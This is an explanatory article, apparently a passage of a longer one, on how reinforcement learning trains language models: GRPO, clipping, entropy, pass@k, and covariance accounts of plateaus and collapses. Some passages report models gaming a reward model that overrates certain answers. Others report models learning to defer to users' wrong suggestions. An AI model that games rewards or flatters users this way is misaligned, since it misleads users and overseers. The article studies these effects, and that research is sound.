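# Reinforcement learning of language models: why gains appear and disappear during training

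## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what a training curve shows

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, usually go through it after they have learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and often to imitate written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains them on whole answers, and it accounts for much of their skill at mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. The gains arrive unevenly. A run's score may stay flat for hundreds of updates and then jump, or it may climb and then lose what it had gained. A run may also end in a reported improvement that nobody else can measure.

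Developers first used reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. People compared pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trained on its scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, was used to train ChatGPT. As Science News noted in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, preferences are subjective, but a program can check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem and mark it 1 or 0. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with RLVR directly after text prediction. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Many open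 replications followed, and many struggled. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported 30 points on AIME from a first run with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported from the same starting model. The team reached 50 after changing several parts of the method, and suggested that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details.

### One training step

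A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy* because it is a rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities. One training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero went roughly as follows.

1. The training program drew 32 questions.
2. The model sampled 16 complete responses to each, 512 in all. One such response is a *rollout*.
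3. A program scored every rollout. It compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.
4. The program turned scores into *advantages*: how far each rollout's reward lay above or below a baseline for the same question.
5. An optimizer adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that tokens from above-baseline rollouts became more probable and tokens from below-baseline rollouts less so.
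6. The updated model sampled new rollouts, and the cycle began again.

In practice, training follows this loop only loosely. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once, split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update per batch. By the last batch, the weights had been updated 15 times since the rollouts were generated. This gap is usually called policy lag.

Sampling and training also tend to run in separate software, and the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. DeepSeek sampled with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, and updated the weights in a different module, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Many systems also put the two jobs on separate processors that work at the same time. A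 reasoning model may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and if everything waits for the slowest answer in a batch, most of the hardware stands idle, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Running both jobs at once avoids that wait but increases policy lag.

### The policy gradient and a worked example

The aim of training is to raise the average reward. That average runs over every response the model could possibly give, far too many to enumerate, so the method needs a way to estimate the right change of weights from a few samples. The *policy gradient* is that estimate:

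$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model receives with those weights. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled rollouts. At position $t$, the model's input is the text $s_t$ (the prompt plus everything written so far), and it picks the token $a_t$, which had probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. A positive advantage $A_t$ pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, in proportion to its size.

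One could use the raw reward in place of the advantage and the formula would still be right on average. It would also be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average gradient unchanged and cuts the noise, as Lambert shows. Older methods got the baseline from a second large model, which had to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares them with each other:

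$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 rollouts in a group of 8 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a false start in a correct rollout is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The DAPO team used rewards of 1 and −1, which give the same advantages after dividing by the standard deviation. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group are correct. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, its advantage is about +2.65.

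If all 8 rollouts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Hard problems usually produce these groups. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will get all 8 rollouts wrong about 92% of the time. Easy problems produce more of them as training goes on. In *DAPO*, the share of prompts that the model always got right kept rising, so each batch held fewer useful prompts. *DAPO* therefore kept sampling until the batch contained only groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Adding this step after its other changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50.

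### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch of rollouts, and a policy that has moved since it wrote them needs a correction and a brake. The full objective, which training tries to maximize, contains both. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

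and the objective averages these terms in two stages:

$$S_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i},\qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

$T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, so $S_i$ is the average over that rollout, and $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ averages over the $G$ rollouts of the group. The *importance ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model, divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. It starts at 1 and changes as the model is updated. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$, commonly 0.2. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, weighted by $\beta$, is the KL penalty.

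*Clipping* works through the minimum in the objective. For a token in a correct rollout with advantage +1.73, raising the probability raises the objective as long as the ratio is below 1.2. Past 1.2, the term stays fixed at $1.2 \times 1.73$ and its gradient is zero. For a token in a wrong rollout, the gradient that lowers its probability becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. If an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient remains to correct it. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio, because updates driven by other tokens can still carry it past 1.2 or 0.8.

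The limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. In an example from the DAPO team, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training stops pushing up a token that starts at probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The team concluded that ordinary clipping holds back unlikely tokens that might lead to a new approach, and raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of its main R1 model, which allows an elevenfold increase and leaves no lower limit. It reported that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while high values can make training unstable.

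The *KL penalty* discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before training. For each token, GRPO estimates the distance between the two as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. If the two probabilities are equal, $x = 1$ and the distance is zero. If the current model gives a token 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.25, then $x = 0.5$ and the distance is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied this distance by a $\beta$ of 0.04, giving a penalty of roughly 0.008. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.001, forty times smaller, and its reference model was replaced with the current model every 400 steps. The DAPO team dropped the penalty because they thought a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Two runs that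 are both called GRPO can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they keep the model close to the reference.

### Entropy and pass@k

Almost every study of these runs also reports *entropy*, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are: $H = -\sum p \log p$, summed over the possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy is 0.17, and if the model is certain of its next token, entropy is zero. In the DAPO team's early runs, entropy fell fast and some groups of rollouts became nearly identical, a failure known as entropy collapse. Identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so the calculation in the worked example gives them an advantage of zero.

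*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, one samples $n$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 correct answers out of 200, where pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.948. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), found that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@$k$.

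Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of ten problems a quarter of the time, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@10 is about 0.94. If after training it solves five of them every time and the other five never, its pass@1 doubles to 0.5 and its pass@10 drops to 0.5. Whether the trained model is better depends on how many attempts are allowed per problem.

### The shapes to be explained

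A training curve plots a score against the number of updates. The score may be the reward on the training prompts, which the training loop already computes, or accuracy on a separate test. The two can show different trends, which is the source of several puzzles in this field.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose steadily over 10,400 steps, except for a jump at step 8,200, which occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Average accuracy also hides differences between easy and hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

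In a plateau-then-jump curve, the score barely moves for a long stretch and then rises sharply, which researchers call "grokking". *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in more than one model and task: a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls, and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on another family of puzzles.

*Rise, then collapse.* In the first of those runs, continued training after the surge eventually destroyed performance. Collapse can happen much faster. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on coding problems with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in campaigns of 20 steps. Accuracy peaked within tens of updates and then fell sharply, typically around step 17, so a check at the end of the campaign would come too late. The pattern recurred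 across several seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). How far a score must fall to count as a collapse is a matter of convention. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), on training models to reason more briefly, counts a run as collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps and the reasoning has shrunk below a set length. Few papers define collapse so explicitly, so collapse rates are hard to compare.

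Reward can rise while test accuracy stays flat or falls. When DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept going up as accuracy on Codeforces programming problems went down, because the model had found answers that the reward model overrated. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows the same divergence without human preferences. Its experiments used the majority answer among a model's own rollouts as the answer key. At first this worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, at every setting tried, the reward kept rising while its agreement with the true answers fell and test accuracy fell too, so the reward curve alone did not reveal the decline.

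### Three ways a gain can disappear

The simplest explanation for a drop in the training curve is that the model got worse: it could solve problems at step 300 that it can't solve at step 500. Researchers can check this by testing saved copies of the weights from both steps under the same conditions. If the earlier copy does better, the loss is real, but that copy still has the ability the later one lost.

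A gain may also be real but fail to carry over to other tests. The DAPO team rewrote its 17,000 training problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes checking reliable, and tested the model on AIME, where every answer is also an integer. A rise from near zero to 50 points is strong evidence of improvement on problems of that kind, but weak evidence of improvement at writing proofs or finding a fault in a large program. Describing the rise as a general improvement would therefore overstate what the test shows the model learned.

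An apparent gain may also not be real. The score before training may have been too low because the prompt suited the untrained model poorly, or the difference may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. DeepSeek averages scores over 64 responses per problem and the DAPO team over 32, which removes most of the randomness from sampling responses but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in earlier training data, can also inflate scores. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with test material, but acknowledges in its supplement that this cannot catch paraphrases, so benchmarks released before 2024 may still be affected.

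### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that a cause is sufficient under stated assumptions. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that large gaps between easy and hard problems produce plateaus and sudden jumps in a multi-step reasoning task, but it varies only the number of steps per problem, and a plateau in another run may have a different cause. An experiment that changes a single factor can identify a cause in that setup, provided someone repeats it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, every run with a length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and the first run without the penalty did not, but another run without it, from a different initialization, also collapsed. Observation includes logs of large runs, before-and-after comparisons and measurements inside a model. It is possible at scales where controlled experiments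 require too much computation (DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 processor-hours), but two quantities that move together may share an unrecorded cause. Establishing how often something happens requires replication. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run of Google's small Gemma 4 model whose reward fell to zero. The researchers repeated the run with the same seeds, it did not collapse, and they used the second run for their results. That was reasonable for a paper about confidence, but if the practice is common, published curves will make collapse look rarer than it is.

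## Theory: which behaviours a policy-gradient update makes more common

A reward scores whole responses, but the people who train a model often care about narrower things, such as how often it checks its arithmetic, writes bullet points or goes along with a user's mistake. An update changes how common each habit is by moving probability from some responses to others. For a small update, the change is proportional to the covariance between the habit and the advantage, so a habit becomes more common when responses with it tend to score above the baseline and less common when they tend to score below it. A habit can become more common without causing high scores, as long as it tends to appear in the responses that earn them.

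### Deriving the covariance rule

Give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a trait score $s(x,y)$, for instance 1 if the response checks its answer and 0 if it does not. The trait level $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's responses. Let $\omega(x,y)$ be the probability of a response after the update divided by its probability before. An average over the new model's responses equals an average over the old model's responses with weights $\omega$, so

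$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The last step works because $\omega$ averages to 1. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived this formula for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. The formula is the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

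The full Price equation has one more term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, for changes in the trait scores. This term is zero for any trait visible in the text, such as repeating a user's mistake, because the same response gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for a quantity measured inside the model, because training can change how the model represents the same text.

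Nothing so far depends on reinforcement learning. The advantage enters through $\omega$. If a step of small size $\eta$ multiplies each response's probability by about $1+\eta A(x,y)$, then

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(s, A)\big]$$

Here $\text{Cov}_x$ is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. Each prompt has its own baseline, so differences between prompts drop out. A model that writes long answers mainly to easy problems earns more reward on its long answers, but that alone does not make its answers longer. Length rises only if longer answers score better than shorter answers to the same problem.

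Large steps, clipping and repeated updates on one batch all make $\omega$ differ from $1+\eta A$. So does the fact that a neural network has no separate entry for each response. It uses the same weights for every prompt, and an update meant for one response changes the others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, gives the first-order formula:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_i) = \eta\sum_j A_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

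The sum runs over the sampled responses $y_j$, and $g_j$ is the change in the weights that would raise the probability of $y_j$ fastest. The inner product $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ is large when the same change in the weights would make both responses more likely. This also holds when $y_i$ answers a prompt that was not in the batch, so a behaviour rewarded on algebra problems can spread to geometry problems.

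This overlap can also make correct responses less likely. Suppose the gradients of the wrong responses are 1.5 times as long as those of the correct ones, and the cosine similarity between any two gradients is at least 0.8. Since $0.8\times1.5$ exceeds 1, a result in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* implies that the update lowers the probability of every response in the group. The lost probability goes to unscored responses that the model did not sample.

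### Three strategies, two of them correct

A small example shows what the rule does to equally good behaviours. A model can attack a problem with strategy A, which it uses half the time, strategy B, which it uses a tenth of the time, or strategy C. Strategies A and B always give the right answer and C never does. The average reward is 0.6, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one has −0.6. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which scales all the numbers equally.)

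The model has an adjustable score $z_c$ for each strategy $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to $z_c$ is $\pi_c A_c$, the strategy's probability times its advantage.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient on score | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
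| A | 0.50 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 0.593 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.04 | 0.101 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.306 |

A and B are equally correct, but A's score rises five times as fast because the model uses A five times as often before the step. After the step, A is about 5.9 times as common as B. If training continues with exact gradients, B's probability soon starts to fall, when A's reaches about 0.56, even though B never gives a wrong answer.

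Each gradient in the table is also the covariance between using that strategy and the advantage. The natural policy gradient would change the probabilities themselves in proportion to these covariances, at least for small steps. A and B would then grow by the same percentage, and A would stay 5 times as common as B. So A's growing relative lead over B comes from the ordinary gradient and not from the covariance rule alone. Real training uses neither method in pure form, since it adjusts shared weights with a more elaborate optimizer. The example doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a large model.

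Sampling also disadvantages rare strategies. In a group of 8 rollouts, B fails to appear about 43% of the time, and then its score does not change. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similar model to study how behaviours common at the start of reinforcement learning get a head start, which Geodesic calls rich-get-richer dynamics.

This is the theoretical case for *sharpening*, the idea that reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses the model could already produce without adding new ones. In the example, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69 after one step only because probability shifts among existing strategies. If the preference for A carries over to problems that only B can solve, the model will solve fewer of those problems even with many attempts, and pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises.

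The argument does not rule out new abilities. A strategy with a probability of one in a million has a positive covariance if it works. With a steady advantage of +0.4 and natural-gradient steps of size 0.1, its probability would grow about 4% per step and reach one in ten after roughly 290 steps. But that calculation uses exact averages. In a run that samples 512 rollouts per step, the strategy would probably not appear once in those 290 steps, so the updates could not reinforce it unless reinforcing a related behaviour first made it more common through the shared weights.

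### When entropy falls and when it rises

Entropy obeys a covariance formula too. Treat A, B and C as possible next tokens instead of strategies. For any smooth change in the probabilities,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\text{Cov}\Big(\log\pi,\ \frac{d\log\pi}{dt}\Big)$$

as *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows by differentiating the definition. Entropy falls when probable tokens tend to gain in percentage terms and improbable ones tend to lose, and it rises when the pattern is the other way round.

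Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), worked out what this means for a policy-gradient step on softmax scores:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ in front of the advantage. If A were the only correct choice, entropy would fall by $0.036\,\eta$ under the ordinary gradient and $0.125\,\eta$ under the natural one. If B were the only correct choice, entropy would rise by $0.019\,\eta$ and $0.136\,\eta$ respectively. A model that is usually right therefore tends to lose entropy as it trains, because its most likely tokens are mostly the ones that are rewarded. Entropy rises when training rewards unlikely choices or penalises likely ones.

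When both A and B are correct, the ordinary gradient lowers entropy by about $0.017\,\eta$, while the natural gradient raises it by about $0.011\,\eta$. Whether entropy rises or falls can therefore depend on the optimizer, even when the rewards and starting probabilities are the same.

That sensitivity may explain why the formula predicts entropy changes poorly in real runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance terms with the measured step-to-step entropy change and found generally small rank correlations. The suggested reason is that the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while training used a different optimizer. The identity for $dH/dt$ remains true, but a token's advantage is too inaccurate a substitute for the actual change in its log-probability. The formula still helps explain why entropy tends to fall over a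 run, and the experiments that try to prevent this build on it.

### Why very hard and very easy prompts teach little

The covariance rule also applies to correctness itself. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the advantage before any scaling is $r-p$, and

$$\text{Cov}(r,\ r-p) = p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 when the model solves the prompt half the time and about 0.01 when it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. The first-order increase in accuracy is therefore about 25 times smaller at 1% or 99% than at 50%. The difference is larger with the ordinary gradient. For a choice between one correct and one wrong strategy, accuracy then rises by $2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ per step, which is more than 600 times smaller at 1% than at 50%.

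Razin and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the spread of rewards among the model's own responses shrinks, even when the average reward is far below the best possible. The result also covers graded rewards, so if a reward model gives every response to a prompt nearly the same score, the gradient is small even if that score is low.

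GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cuts the 25-fold gap to about 5-fold when the group is large enough to estimate it. At a 1% success rate, this rarely helps in groups of 8, because most of those groups contain no correct answers. A model trained only on such prompts may improve very slowly for a long time, which is one factor in theories of plateaus.

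### Checking the account against trained models

Soubki and colleagues first tested the Price equation on an artificial policy for which they could compute everything exactly. The policy chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The researchers call this *trait hitchhiking*.

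They then looked for hitchhiking in a Qwen language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the condition. A control condition had no suggestions. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. They trained each condition for 100 updates with three seeds.

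Models trained with user suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models in the control condition or on those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. One that is right half the time can be more accurate than a weak model's own arithmetic, so following it is correlated with reward. Models can therefore learn to defer to users who are wrong even when, as here, the grader checks for correct answers throughout training.

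The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every wrong suggestion. Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 updates on grade-school word problems. The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they read the features, which kept the trait scores fixed. Estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. The features mostly stopped changing after 3 to 5 steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving, so these features did not track all of the later learning.

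These small errors are weaker evidence than they appear, because Soubki and colleagues calculated $\omega$ from the model before and after each update, and with the true $\omega$ and fixed trait scores the equation holds by definition. The experiments show that a few hundred samples are enough to estimate the equation's terms and that rewarding correctness can promote deference, but not that anyone could have predicted the changes beforehand. The paper describes the equation as a form of accounting.

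Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with the more causal aim of measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it and report verifying it on several training pipelines and models. They are mainly interested in misaligned traits, because developers who know which pressure makes such a trait more common can change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait.

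### Forecasting the effect of a changed reward

A real forecast has to use information from before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried this for a common practical problem. Reward models often give high scores to long, heavily formatted answers, and developers edit the reward model to remove the bias without knowing how the chatbot will respond. If the covariance rule holds, the change in a feature $f$ should be

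$$\Delta \bar f \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\ r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where $\bar f$ is the feature's average and $\kappa$ reflects the step size and the number of steps. Evaluating the covariance takes only a sample of the current model's responses, scored by the old and new reward models.

The team retrained a reward model in eight versions that raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, left these rewards unchanged. They started from six separately trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot and did one 200-step run for each pairing of copy and reward model, 54 runs in total. They computed every forecast before the first run, from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. They trained with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout's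 reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

The team excluded two versions under a rule fixed in advance, because their answers grew until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting models in 20 of 24 cases, and the direction was correct in all 20. The forecast explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length, on a scale where 0% is no better than predicting no change. The team fitted the coefficient $\kappa$ to these results, so the size of the predicted changes was not purely a prediction. With the fitted values held fixed, the forecast explained 66% of the change for three ordinary replacements of the reward model. In a separate batch of runs with GRPO, it explained 75%, again with a fitted coefficient.

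The team also tried predicting behaviour from how much the reward model's score dropped when they deleted a feature from a response. This more obvious method did much worse, explaining 50% of the change overall and only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. When the reward model rewarded headings more, long answers also scored higher because they tended to contain headings, and the chatbot wrote longer answers. Predicting behaviour therefore requires knowing both which features the reward model rewards and what tends to appear alongside them in the chatbot's own responses.

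The forecast failed to predict which edits would make the reward misleading later in training. The researchers measured this as the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score of two stronger ones. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six versions almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the order had largely reversed (−0.77). The reversal also occurred with GRPO and in a repeat that gave every reward model the same initial spread of scores, but not for the three ordinary replacements.

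The covariance describes the model only at the time of sampling, and training then changes the model. After edits that made headings less valuable, behaviour had shifted two to three times as much as forecast by step 200. In one such run, the team recalculated the covariance at step 400 and found that the incentive had doubled. In another, with a weaker KL penalty, it had changed sign. The team suspected that the ranking reversed because some versions moved the model much further than others. A follow-up test confirmed that cuts in value moved the model further than increases of the same size, but the stronger reward models' scores did not fall as the distance grew. The cause of the reversal is still unknown.

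In theory, the KL penalty should not affect the initial response but should limit the eventual shift, halving it each time $\beta$ doubles. In 18 further runs, the initial response did not depend on $\beta$, as predicted, but each doubling reduced the eventual shift by only about 27% on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimization contains an additional, implicit restraint. A model with such a restraint fits the runs in which formatting became more valuable but not those in which it became less valuable.

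## Theory and constructed tasks: why progress stalls and then jumps

A model learns very little from problems it almost never solves, and it may almost never solve a long problem even when each step is easy. Suppose a solution takes $L$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $q$, and a single mistake spoils the final answer. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the chance of a reward is $q^L$. With $q = 0.8$, that is about 33% for a 5-step problem and 0.12% for a 30-step problem.

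GRPO also needs both correct and incorrect rollouts in the same group. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of rollouts, out of $N$, that carry a nonzero gradient when the success rate is $p$:

$$\hat N(p) = N\left[1 - p^N - (1-p)^N\right]$$

In groups of 8, this is about 7.7 for the 5-step problem and 0.08 for the 30-step problem, so about 99% of the groups on the longer problem provide no learning signal. The reward also doesn't indicate where an attempt failed. A rollout with 29 correct steps and one mistake scores zero, the same as a rollout of nonsense.

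The same formula shows how the model can get past this barrier, because $q^L$ rises steeply as $q$ approaches 1.

| Chance of getting each step right | Reward rate, 5 steps | Reward rate, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.12% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% |

If both problems use the same kind of step, practice on the short one can raise $q$ from 0.80 to 0.95. The model then solves the long problem about one time in five, even if it had never earned a reward on it before.

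### How gaps in difficulty produce plateaus

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* proves a version of this for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and must apply the operations in order to find the final state. This is like following a list of instructions to move the hand of a clock with $d$ hours, except that the proof uses a different kind of operation, for which the order matters. The network has a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each operation in the list gets, followed by a frozen component that already applies any one operation correctly. Training only has to teach the attention layer which operation belongs to which step.

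Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Apart from a small chance of guessing correctly, the reward is about $\Delta^L$, and the gradient that sharpens the attention is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor is tiny while the model is bad at problems of length $L$, and the second is tiny once the model is good at them. At the start of training, the gradient on long problems shrinks exponentially with their length. Supervised training on worked solutions gives feedback at every step, and it can provably learn problems that are too long for reinforcement learning to begin making progress on.

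They then mix problems of several lengths, each about $R$ times as long as the one before. No schedule puts the short problems first, but they are the first to produce a usable gradient. They call this an *implicit curriculum*. Whether it runs smoothly depends on whether the longer problems start to produce a gradient before the shorter ones stop.

Longer lists need sharper attention, because the layer divides its weight among all the operations. If the correct operation has a score $s$ higher than each of the others, its share of the weight is $e^s/(e^s+L-1)$. On 5-step problems, this share is 78% when it reaches one half on 15-step problems, and 89% when it reaches one half on 35-step problems. The remaining error on the short problems falls exponentially as the correct operation's share grows, so these problems provide a much weaker training signal when the gap in length is larger.

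The theorem gives the wait between reaching 99% reward on one length and reaching 1% on the next. If $R$ grows without limit as the number of states $d$ grows, then, ignoring the step size, the maximum length and logarithmic factors, the wait is proportional to $d^{\,C-1}$, where $C$ is a constant set by the frozen component. The climb from 1% to 99% is then far shorter, taking time at most proportional to the problem's length. If $R$ stays bounded, the wait is shorter by a power of $d$. During a plateau, training on the short problems still sharpens the attention, although the reward curve does not show it.

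Simulations with a 96-hour clock partly matched these predictions. When trained on problems of a single length, the model learned 5-step problems but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step ones. When training mixed all three lengths, progress on shorter problems carried over to longer ones. In a mixture of 5-step and 35-step problems, reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero, as the predicted plateau implies, but the predicted jump did not occur before the run ended.

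The researchers also trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, rewarding only the exact product. When trained on one length at a time, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy on 3-digit and 4-digit numbers within 100 updates. Its accuracy on 5-digit numbers stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply 4-, 5- and 6-digit numbers and could then multiply numbers of up to 9 digits.

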